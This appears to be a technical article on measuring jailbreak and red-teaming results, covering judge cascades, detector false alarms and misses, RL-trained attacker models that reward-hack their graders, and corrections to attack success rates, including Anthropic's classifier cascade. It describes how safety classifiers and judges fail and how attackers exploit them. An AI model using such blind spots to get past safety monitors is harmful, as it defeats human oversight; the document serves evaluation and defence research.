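The judge can correct the screen's false alarms but not its misses, because it only checks what the screen flags. The missed failures don't appear in the results, so a target can look safe because the screen is bad at detecting some kinds of failure.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a cascade to test three Anthropic models. A fast scorer rated responses during the attacks. Five judges from different companies then reread every apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the scorer's flags, depending on the model and the attack. By the panel's standard, the scorer alone would have overstated one success rate more than sixfold.

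This design can lower a success rate but cannot raise it. The panel read only 6,840 of about 149,000 attempts. If even 1% of the other 142,000 were real failures, they would add about 1,400 to the 3,217 that the panel confirmed.

*AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, shows how rechecking negative verdicts can change the measured harm rate. A Claude Haiku judge found harm in 92 of 178 attempts. GPT-5.4 then judged all 178 independently, rejecting 3 of the 92 positive verdicts and finding partial harm in 11 of the other 86 attempts. Checking only the positives would have lowered the harm rate from 52% to 50%, but checking everything raised it to 56%.

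Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when doctors confirm mainly positive results, a test appears to miss fewer cases than it does. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. If those patients are typical of all patients with the same scan result, the scan's recall across all 500 is 57%.

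The remedy is to check a random sample of what the screen drops. Lawyers do this when software picks out the documents likely to be relevant to a court case and people read only those. They call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile *elusion*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and that the field became oddly fixated on this number.

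An estimate accurate to within two percentage points is far too coarse for the $1,200 campaign, where the screen drops 490,000 responses and 2% of them would be 9,800 failures. A sample with no failures gives a tighter bound, putting the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, where n is the sample size. Even so, if a sample of 2,399 contained no failures, there could still be up to about 600 among the dropped responses.

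A sample is therefore very unlikely to find the one-in-100,000 failure, of which the screen drops only one or two examples. It is useful for finding a fairly common kind of failure that the screen ignores. Suppose the tester sets aside $175 of the $1,200:

- $100 pays a person to read 200 dropped responses. If the screen always misses a failure mode that makes up 1% of the dropped responses, the person has an 87% chance of seeing at least one example.
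- $50 pays the judge to read another 5,000. If a failure mode makes up one in 1,000 of the dropped responses, the judge has a 99% chance of flagging at least one.
- $25 pays a person to check the roughly 50 false alarms that the judge would raise.

The remaining money buys about 427,000 attempts, and the chance of finding the rare failure falls from 96% to 94%. The person still needs to check a sample because the judge may miss the same failures as the screen.

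Testers may want to sample responses that scored just below the threshold, where failures are likely to be more common. This helps them adjust the threshold but misses failures that scored far below it, so part of the sample should be drawn from all the responses below the threshold. Testers should also set the sample size in advance. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns against repeating the check until it passes, because an unusually clean sample may eventually come up by chance. An inadequate screen with a 10% chance of passing each check has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five.

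### Whether the judge corrects the screen's mistakes

A cascade works best when the judge correctly classifies the cases the screen gets wrong. Two studies tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev to pick the better of two answers. When Jev's confidence was too low, they used GPT-6 instead, which cost 277 times as much per judgment. On the first two benchmarks, they accepted Jev's verdict if its probability was at least 0.9, a threshold they had fixed before the test.

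| Test | Sent to GPT-6 | Jev's accuracy | Cascade's accuracy | GPT-6's accuracy | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mostly ordinary preferences | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, difficult questions of correctness | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Live test on two new sets of questions | 74% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

The cascade stayed close to GPT-6's accuracy throughout, but it saved much less where Jev was weak.

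For the live test, Li, Miao and colleagues chose a threshold for each set using 100 labelled pairs. They compared the cascade's accuracy with that of GPT-6 on every pair, then took the most permissive threshold that kept the loss of accuracy to at most two percentage points at the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. In simulations, when they used the average loss instead, the actual loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of cases. The pessimistic estimate reduced this to about 5%.

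Red-teamers should apply this caution to recall, because accuracy is misleading when failures are rare.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found less benefit. They compared Jev with language-model judges on tasks such as rating essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. When Jev was confidently wrong, the judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Cascades that started with Jev mainly saved money. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

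The studies' results probably differ because their tasks do. On JudgeBench, where a stronger model can often work out the right answer, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. Ratings of essays and conversations depend more on how people interpret the criteria, and judgments of harm often do too. Li, Miao and colleagues also found that when Jev checked general responses for false statements without a reference text, its confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. Testers should therefore measure how often the judge corrects the screen's errors on responses from their own campaign.

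A cascade can also leave difficult cases undecided. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used human-labelled examples to set thresholds that guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people. With a target of 80% on chatbot conversations, their cascade judged 79.1% of the items, and models cheaper than GPT-4 handled 88.1% of those. In a red-teaming campaign, people could review the undecided items. The guarantee assumes that new items resemble the labelled ones, which may not hold as the attacker changes its prompts. Sun, Chen and Li (2026) explain in *When Efficiency Backfires* that cascades can fail under adversarial inputs because later models never receive what an early stage filters out.

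### A cascade in production

Anthropic uses a cascade to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of the system. The table shows how much computation each version uses relative to the previous generation of safeguards.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found by red-teamers | Production traffic refused |
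|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier reads everything | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

In the version with two classifiers, the small one used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Cunningham and colleagues could set the small classifier's threshold low because a flag led to a second check rather than a refusal. The single classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as this version. Improvements to the larger classifier accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade itself accounted for a factor of about 1.8.

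The small classifier limited the savings because it ran on every exchange. For every 100 exchanges, it used as much compute as 33 runs of the larger classifier, which ran only ten times. The small classifier therefore accounted for about 77% of the total, and a second stage that used less compute would have saved little.

The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe that reads activations Claude has already computed, so screening costs almost nothing. In a trial on a month of production traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 1% of those escalated. This matches the more favourable assumption in the $1,200 example, although ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline responses than a red-teaming campaign.

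The cascades show no clear loss of robustness, but counts of one, two and five vulnerabilities are too small to rank the systems, and the red-teaming conditions also varied. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The final system therefore combines the probe's and classifier's scores when it judges an escalated exchange. A tester with access to the target's activations could likewise pair a probe with a judge that reads the text, which should reduce shared errors.

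### Escalating when judges disagree

A cascade can also escalate a case when its judges disagree. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) had three judges vote on whether each response was a failure and called a fourth model if they split or if one returned an unusable verdict. The judges split on 7 of 45 test cases. They disagreed on a third of the tasks that required following precise instructions, but on none of the reasoning tasks.

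This saves little money, because three judges still read every response, and it doesn't help when all three make the same mistake. The experiment cannot show how often that happened, because no independent human reviewers checked the verdicts and the target was a deliberately weak model that failed every test. Cheap judges whose errors differ would screen better if any single vote sent a response to the stronger judge, because waiting for a split would leave unanimous false alarms unchecked.

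### Stopping an unpromising attack early

Testers can also screen attacks during the search by abandoning an attack after a few failures. *TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends GPTFUZZER, which tries every new prompt template on every harmful question. It instead takes the questions in random order and drops a template after it fails on 10% of them. Without this rule, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31% of questions, and the average number of queries per success rose from 20 to 66.

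Early stopping can also discard attacks that work only occasionally. If a tester gives up after 20 attempts without a success, an attack that works 10% of the time has a 12% chance of being dropped, and one that works 1% of the time has an 82% chance. If the detector catches only 70% of successful attempts (70% recall), the chance of dropping the 10% attack rises to 23%.

Rescreening saved responses cannot recover these losses, because the tester never made the remaining attempts. Goel and colleagues let the fuzzer select a dropped template again unchanged, so that it can still try the template on the skipped questions. Testers can achieve much the same by reserving a small share of the budget for abandoned attacks chosen at random.

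## How the detector steers the search

Early stopping is one way a detector's verdicts determine what a campaign tries next. Many attackers also copy or learn from the attempts that the detector flagged, so one error can affect many later attempts. The attacker may drift towards responses that the detector wrongly flags, and nothing steers it towards failures that the detector misses. Scoring costs can also affect a search before it starts, if testers choose short, simple tests to save money.

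### How a search learns from false alarms

Suppose a campaign tries three kinds of attack, 1,000 times each (the figures are invented).

| What the attack produces | Harmful responses | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the detector usually recognises | 20 | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Garbled text that looks harmful | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Harm the detector never recognises | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

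If the search divides its next 3,000 attempts in proportion to the flags, almost three quarters go to the garbled text. The ASR rises from 4.5% to 7.9%, but the number of real failures the detector flags falls from 16 to 9, and the number of harmful responses, flagged or not, falls from 70 to about 22. Researchers call this *reward hacking* because the attacker raises its score without achieving what the score should measure.

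Past verdicts can steer a search strongly even when nobody trains the attacker. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that reads examples from a log of its earlier attempts before it writes a new one. LlamaGuard labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The attack success rate was 33.0% when the attacker saw only past successes, 21.7% when it saw a random mixture, and 16.2% when it saw only past failures. LlamaGuard also scored the final results, so part of the gain may come from more false alarms. People checked conversations only from the version with the random mixture.

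The effect may be stronger when testers train the attacker by reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request, and each attack *i* receives a reward r. In the simplest version, r is 1 if the detector flags the response and 0 if it does not. The training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

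A positive A makes the attacker more likely to write similar attacks, and a negative A makes it less likely. In a group of 16 attacks, each flagged attack has an A of 1 if the detector flags eight, but almost 4 if it flags only one. A lone flag therefore has nearly four times as much influence on the attacker, and it is likely to be false when real failures are rare. If errors were independent, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would flag at least one of 16 harmless responses 56% of the time.

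*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports on three training runs with groups of 16. Groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive training signal over the first three updates, but only 2% to 8% over the last three. False alarms probably do the most damage early in training, when they can set the attacker's direction.

### Exploits that researchers have reported

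In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI warned that an attacker could earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. They trained one attacker using only the score from OpenAI's moderation classifier. The classifier scored 96% of this attacker's attacks on GPT-4 Turbo as successful. A second grader, which checked whether each response met the specific goal of the attack, scored none as successful. The training had not rewarded the attacker for meeting those goals, so the second result does not show that the responses were harmless.

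Attackers rewarded with the average of the two graders' scores mostly pursued the moderation score, and met the specific goal only 3% to 15% of the time. They could do this because a response that scores 0.9 with one grader and 0 with the other still averages 0.45. Multiplying the scores would give 0. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses multiplication within its judge's scoring rules, so a response has to meet several criteria to earn much reward.

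More recent work reports similar problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an attack that used repetition to get a high score without revealing anything useful about the defence. Researchers have also added fixed rules to block particular exploits:

- In *GPT-Red*, an attack earns nothing if it changes something that a real attacker could not reach. For jailbreaks, OpenAI's researchers also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and merely ask for a translation or similar change, as well as prompts that do not resemble a plausible conversation.
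- Bullwinkel and colleagues set the score for the attacker's prompt to zero if its formatting suggests that the attacker has answered the harmful request itself.
- They also train the target, which could avoid a high harm score by switching to a language the judge handles poorly. If the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the reply are non-Latin, the target earns nothing.

Each rule is another detector with errors of its own. The plausibility filter, for instance, may reject strange prompts that real attackers would use.

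False alarms make up a larger share of recorded successes as targets improve. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on a set of human-written attacks, the only recorded success was a grading error. An attacker that learned from that result would have picked up information only about the grader.

### How judges performed on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is the largest of these studies to compare judges' verdicts on attack results with human labels. The researchers proceeded as follows:

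1. They randomly chose 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Labelling responses to all 400 would have left too few labels for each combination of attack and target.
2. They ran five attack methods against four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The methods ranged from asking repeatedly without any disguise to GCG-REINFORCE, which uses a judge's score to improve each attack.
3. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the responses from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only those that scored above 0.5.
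4. People rated the remaining responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses and paid workers labelled 4,272.
5. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard 3.

The paper gives the number of labelled responses as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches add up to 6,642. It also swaps two percentages, since the 1,437 responses that people rated as harmful are 22% of the total, not 78%. Almost four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were therefore false alarms according to the human labels.

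For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. Accuracy also varied by target model. On responses to undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was also low. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.64 for one attack to 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for GCG-REINFORCE.

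Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates as most harmful. In one comparison it had the highest attack success rate of any attack, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. False positives accumulate over so many tries. Even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one if it sees 10,000 of them. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

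The judges sometimes agreed on the wrong label. For several of the 100 requests, they were almost unanimous but usually disagreed with the human labels. The researchers also collected 971 responses on which at most one judge was correct. If these came from the same 2,746 responses, they made up 35% of the total. If four judges were each right 57% of the time and their errors were independent, at most one would be correct on only about 22% of responses. The judges evidently erred on many of the same responses, so a majority vote would have corrected fewer errors than a vote among four independent judges.

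The near-chance accuracy applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. The researchers did not label the rest because most were obvious refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. The experiment therefore did not measure how many failures the judges missed among the unflagged responses. If StrongREJECT flagged 5% of a campaign's responses, and another judge classified 57% of those and 99% of the others correctly, that judge's overall accuracy would be 97%.

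However, the second judge in a cascade has to assess these same flagged responses. If it classified 57% of the harmful ones and 57% of the harmless ones correctly, keeping only the responses it confirmed as harmful would raise precision from 22% to just 27%. It would pass 43% of the screen's false alarms, whereas earlier examples assumed between 1% and 20%.

The paper is less conclusive about whether optimisation itself causes the errors. The researchers plotted human ratings of harmfulness over several attacks and found that they stayed roughly flat. Flat ratings might suggest that the attacks were exploiting the judge, but the judges' scores did not rise consistently either. The plot also included only flagged responses, so it would have missed any improvement in an attack that produced harmful responses more often as it continued without making each flagged response more harmful.

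### Failures that earn no reward

A missed failure has the opposite effect from a false alarm. In GRPO, if the detector flags none of the 16 attacks in a group, all the rewards are equal, A is zero for every attack, and the attacker learns nothing from them. Suppose a kind of attack causes a real failure 4% of the time. With perfect recall, 48% of groups would contain at least one flag. Lowering recall to 20% would cut this to 12%, so the attacker would learn much more slowly. With a recall of zero, the attacker would never learn to use that kind of attack, even if the attack had already succeeded many times.

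Searches that choose among topics can have the same problem. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts by sampling topics uniformly, then gives more weight to those that lead to successful attacks. After each success, a judge's score can raise the topic's weight by up to 20%, and a second model's score can add up to another 20%. The weights sum to 1, so a topic that never earns a high score gets a shrinking share of the attempts. A cap keeps any one topic from dominating, and a success also raises the weight of related topics. These measures help the search explore around what it has found, but they do not help with a whole category of harm that the detector cannot recognise.

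The second model in *ARES* is a reward model, which developers use to score a language model's responses during training. Liang and colleagues look for cases where the target gives a harmful response and the reward model rates it highly. Such failures are a particular problem for a developer who reuses the reward model as a detector. Training has already removed many of the failures that the reward model can detect, so an unusually large share of the remaining failures are probably ones it misses. The campaign would then find few failures, and the target would look safer than it is.

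Some kinds of harm are also easier to detect than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied between categories, and raises the possibility that safety tests favour harms that judges recognise easily. The benchmark it proposes keeps only the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same results to choose the requests and to measure the gain. The smaller set may be useful for comparing attacks, but a campaign that used only those requests would leave out the harms most in need of human review.

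### Success and diversity

An attacker can reach a high success rate by repeating one attack that works, so a campaign with a high success rate may find only one failure mode. Beutel and colleagues measured both success and the diversity of attack styles. They calculated diversity as the average distance between embeddings of the attacks, after removing differences in the attacks' goals.

| How the attacker worked (2024) | Success rate | Style diversity |
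|---|---|---|
| Prompting from one example, no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Added reward for differing from earlier batches | 69% | 0.21 |
| Added rewards for the specific goal and for staying close to a varied example | 89% | 0.31 |
| Same, plus a reward for differing in style from its own past attempts | 79% | 0.48 |

The trade-off persists in newer work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO tended to make attacks more alike, and that two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect in three runs, each with 24 updates to the attacker. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 0–4% to 58–85%, while the average distance between attacks on the same request fell by 37% to 39%. Part of this fall came from the attacks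 becoming longer. Among attacks of similar length, the distance fell by 28% to 32%. One of seven broad strategies accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% at the end.

The HarmBench classifier was used both to reward the attacker and to score the results, and nobody checked its labels by hand. Tava acknowledges that what the classifier tends to flag may have contributed to the change in strategy. The attacker may have settled on what worked best against the target, what the classifier flagged most readily, or a mix of both.

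In the follow-up experiment, Tava tested whether the attacks became less diverse because the target was learning to resist them. They became less diverse even against a fixed target, and did so sooner. After 12 updates, the attacker kept 50% of its original diversity against a fixed target and 89% against one that was also training. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. Each condition was run only once, so the early difference may be partly chance. In the three original runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks at all 72 updates, so rewarding only success keeps pushing the attacker towards a narrower range of attacks.

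Better training can recover much of the variety. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards an attacker for using strategies that are rare within its group and for varying the content of its prompts. Across three target models, the attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest alternative, and it kept a high success rate against the model it trained on. For *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's researchers used several targets instead. In early runs with one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while training against many targets encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

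Methods that reward variety still have the detector's blind spots. Song, Liu and colleagues reward variety only when a judge has scored the attack above a threshold. This stops the attacker from earning rewards for attacks that are unusual but useless, but the attacker also gets no variety reward for finding a new kind of failure if the judge misses it.

### Short, single-turn tests in English

No published experiment appears to have varied the cost of detection and recorded how testers redesign their campaigns in response. The claim that costly detection favours short, single-turn tests in English is therefore an inference from cost calculations and from researchers' choices.

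Long conversations take many tokens to judge. Suppose each turn adds 500 tokens and a judge rereads the whole conversation after every turn. Over ten turns, it reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 27,500 tokens, 55 times as many as for a single exchange. If it reads only the newest turn each time, the total falls to 5,000, but it cannot detect harm spread across several replies.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) chose the second option. The experiment covered 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, with five harmful goals and three targets: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models judged each new reply without seeing the earlier ones. Four conversations ended in a successful attack, three in the first round and one in the second. About 260 of the 336 judge calls were made in later rounds, which produced no successes.

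The experiment is weak evidence that long conversations are a waste of money, because the attacker had trained only on single prompts. In earlier trials of up to 30 turns, it gradually drifted from its goal and began to copy the target's polite tone. It never received the judges' scores, so it was not exploiting them, but it also could not use them to correct the drift. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but cancelled them because of the cost. At the same rate, they would have needed about 134,000 judge calls and more than 400 hours on four high-end GPUs, so detection was only part of the expense.

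Other researchers have made similar choices, though not always to save resources. Beutel and colleagues removed every example with more than one user message from their jailbreaking data and gave no reason. Tava tested only single-turn attacks and had to truncate some long answers to fit the HarmBench classifier's input limit. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a rule against non-Latin replies in training, which takes almost no compute. Translating the replies or using a judge that handles more languages would probably take more.

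A detector can also make long tests look less worthwhile than they are. Mehrabi and colleagues ran the same attacker with one turn and with three, and trained reviewers labeled samples of the conversations.

| Length of conversation | ASR according to LlamaGuard | ASR according to people |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | 13.7% | 6% |
| Three turns | 21.7% | 27.4% |

LlamaGuard overstated the success of the short attacks and understated that of the longer ones. If a three-turn conversation costs three times as much as a single turn, single turns look better by LlamaGuard's figures, with 13.7 successes for the price of 100 single turns compared with 7.2 for three-turn conversations. By the human labels, three-turn conversations do better, with 9.1 successes compared with 6. The human figure for single turns comes from only 250 conversations, and the true rate could be from about 4% to 10%, so three-turn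 conversations are probably, though not certainly, more productive. Even so, a tester who relied on LlamaGuard could easily have chosen the less productive test.

### Checks to make during a campaign

Testers should steer the search with one detector and score the results with another that the attacker never learns from. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge and measured attack success with the HarmBench classifier. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) also used a separate judge for its final results, and human reviewers largely agreed with the automated scores. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used different measures of success for training and testing.

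The tester has to keep the second detector out of every decision about the search. If the tester saves ten versions of an attacker and picks the one that scores best on the second detector, that detector also steers the search. The tester can use a few hundred labelled responses to check that the two detectors make different mistakes.

A tester can look for reward hacking by having people check a random sample of flagged responses from each part of the campaign, for example 100 from each quarter.

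| Part of campaign | Responses flagged | Flags confirmed, out of 100 | Estimated rate of confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 2% | 50 | 1.0% |
| Second quarter | 4% | 45 | 1.8% |
| Third quarter | 8% | 25 | 2.0% |
| Fourth quarter | 14% | 10 | 1.4% |

The detector's figures suggest that the attacker kept improving, but nearly all the progress came in the first half of the campaign. In the last quarter, flags rose by 75% with no sign of more real failures. The tester should return to an earlier version of the attacker, correct the steering detector using the false alarms, and continue from there. Reading 400 responses at 30 seconds each takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes. Reviewers should see the responses in random order and without scores, so that they don't expect later ones to be worse. The review should take place while the campaign is running, because a plot made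 at the end comes too late to save the money spent on false alarms.

Testers should also count attempts, flags and confirmed failure modes separately for each category of harm, each language and each length of conversation. A single total can hide that most successes came from one category. If a category has few flags, the tester should check how many attempts it received, because the search may have abandoned it early. If it received many attempts, people should read some of the target's unflagged responses in that category to find out whether the target resisted the attacks or the detector missed the failures.

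One safeguard is to reserve part of the budget for each category, however many flags it produces. With ten categories, guaranteeing each one 3% of the attempts leaves 70% for the search to allocate. The reserved attempts will usually produce fewer flags and so lower the campaign's ASR, but they provide responses from categories the search would otherwise have dropped.

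## Correcting the reported success rate

A campaign's ASR is the share of attempts that the detector flags, and some of those flags are wrong. A tester who knows the detector's error rates can correct the ASR with a short formula. If the error rates are unknown, the tester can have people label a sample of the responses and estimate the true success rate from their labels.

### From flags back to failures

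The expected ASR, introduced earlier, adds the real failures that the detector flags to its false alarms. If α is the true failure rate,

ASR = recall × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α).

Collecting the terms that contain α gives

ASR = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × α.

Each percentage point of real failures therefore raises the ASR by (recall − false-positive rate) points. To recover the true rate, the tester rearranges the formula:

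α = (ASR − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the judge had 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and it reported an ASR of 6.5%. The corrected rate is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%, which is the true rate.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language-model judges. The correction assumes that recall is higher than the false-positive rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the two are equal, the detector flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its flags give no information about the true rate. The formula gives a negative answer if the measured ASR happens to fall below the false-positive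 rate, and testers then usually report zero.

### Errors that cancel

A second judge, with 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would report 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 1.98% for the same target. This is almost exactly the true rate of 2%, but only because the judge misses about ten failures in every 1,000 responses and wrongly flags about ten harmless ones.

The errors cancel at just one true rate:

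α = false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + 1 − recall).

This judge's errors cancel at a true failure rate of 1.96%. If developers improved the target until only 0.2% of responses were failures, the reported rate would be 1.1%. If the target got worse and 10% were failures, the reported rate would be 5.9%. The judge would understate both changes. The first judge's errors cancel at a true rate of 20%, so it overstates any rate below that.

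Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found a similar case in real data. They ran eight detectors on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled 48 responses (4.6%) as harmful. The table shows four of the detectors.

| Detector | Failures missed, out of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, out of 992 | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
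| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

Of these four, the moderation service came closest to the true rate, although it found only 13 of the 48 failures and more than three quarters of its flags were wrong. An ASR that matches the human rate is therefore not evidence that the detector works, and the tester has to compare the detector's verdicts with human verdicts on individual responses.

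### How accurately testers need to know the error rates

When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate greatly changes the corrected rate. The next table applies the formula to the same ASR of 6.5% with slightly different error rates.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 4% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 5% | 2.3% |
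| 90% | 5% | 1.8% |

One percentage point in the false-positive rate matters far more than ten points in recall, because 98% of the responses are harmless. To measure a false-positive rate of 5% to within one point with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 1,800 harmless responses, which takes 15 hours at 30 seconds each. With only 200 labels, the margin of error is three points, and the corrected success rate could be anything from zero to almost 6%.

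Lee and colleagues give a formula for the total uncertainty. Let R be the recall and F the false-positive rate. If the detector judges n responses in the campaign, and people have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses to measure its errors, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + α²R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R − F)².

The first term comes from the limited size of the campaign. Even if the tester knew the recall R and false-positive rate F exactly, 1,000 responses would give a corrected rate of 2% plus or minus 2 percentage points. The second term comes from uncertainty about F and the third from uncertainty about R. Because the third is multiplied by α², it is tiny when failures are rare. For the judge in the example, the most efficient way to divide the labeling is about 27 harmless responses for every harmful one.

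All three terms are divided by (R − F)², the square of the gap between recall and the false-positive rate, so a weak detector amplifies every source of error. Halving that gap doubles the margin of error if nothing else changes.

### Errors that differ between targets

A detector's errors can distort a comparison between two targets even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The expected ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

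The figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

Correcting each system's reported rate with its own error rates gives 50% for both. If the tester measured error rates only on system A and used them for both, system B's corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 73%. The correction would widen the false difference from 14 points to 23.

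In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the choice of detector changed which model looked safer. By the human labels, one attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, which is too close to distinguish them. With the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. With OpenAI's moderation service, they were 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 failures, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation service wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, 32 of which appear to have been refusals. Many of the requests were about bombs or other weapons, and the service reads only the response, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can trigger a flag.

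The human labels come from one person, so they are useful for comparison but not definitive. Still, the moderation service's mistakes on refusals would be mistakes under almost any definition of harm.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much shared error rates can bias a comparison between models. The experiment used exam questions instead of attacks, so the true scores were known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points that wrongly ruled out Gemma being more accurate.

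The judge's recall for correct answers exceeded its false-positive rate by 38 percentage points for Qwen but only 9 for Gemma. When Fiedler corrected each model with its own error rates, the interval for the difference between them ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. This interval reflects the uncertainty better but is too wide to help choose between the models. Fiedler recommends reporting the gap between recall and the false-positive rate for each model, with a confidence interval, before relying on a corrected comparison. These gaps are only a warning sign. On mathematics questions, they looked similar for the two models, yet correcting with shared error rates still produced a clear difference between models that were practically tied.

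An attack that produces garbled text or translations may cause more false positives than a plain request, so a tester who compares attacks should label responses from each one.

### How repeated attempts inflate the rate

False positives accumulate when a campaign counts a goal as achieved after any flagged response. With a false-positive rate F and independent errors, a goal with no real failures receives at least one flag in K attempts with probability

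1 − (1 − F)^K.
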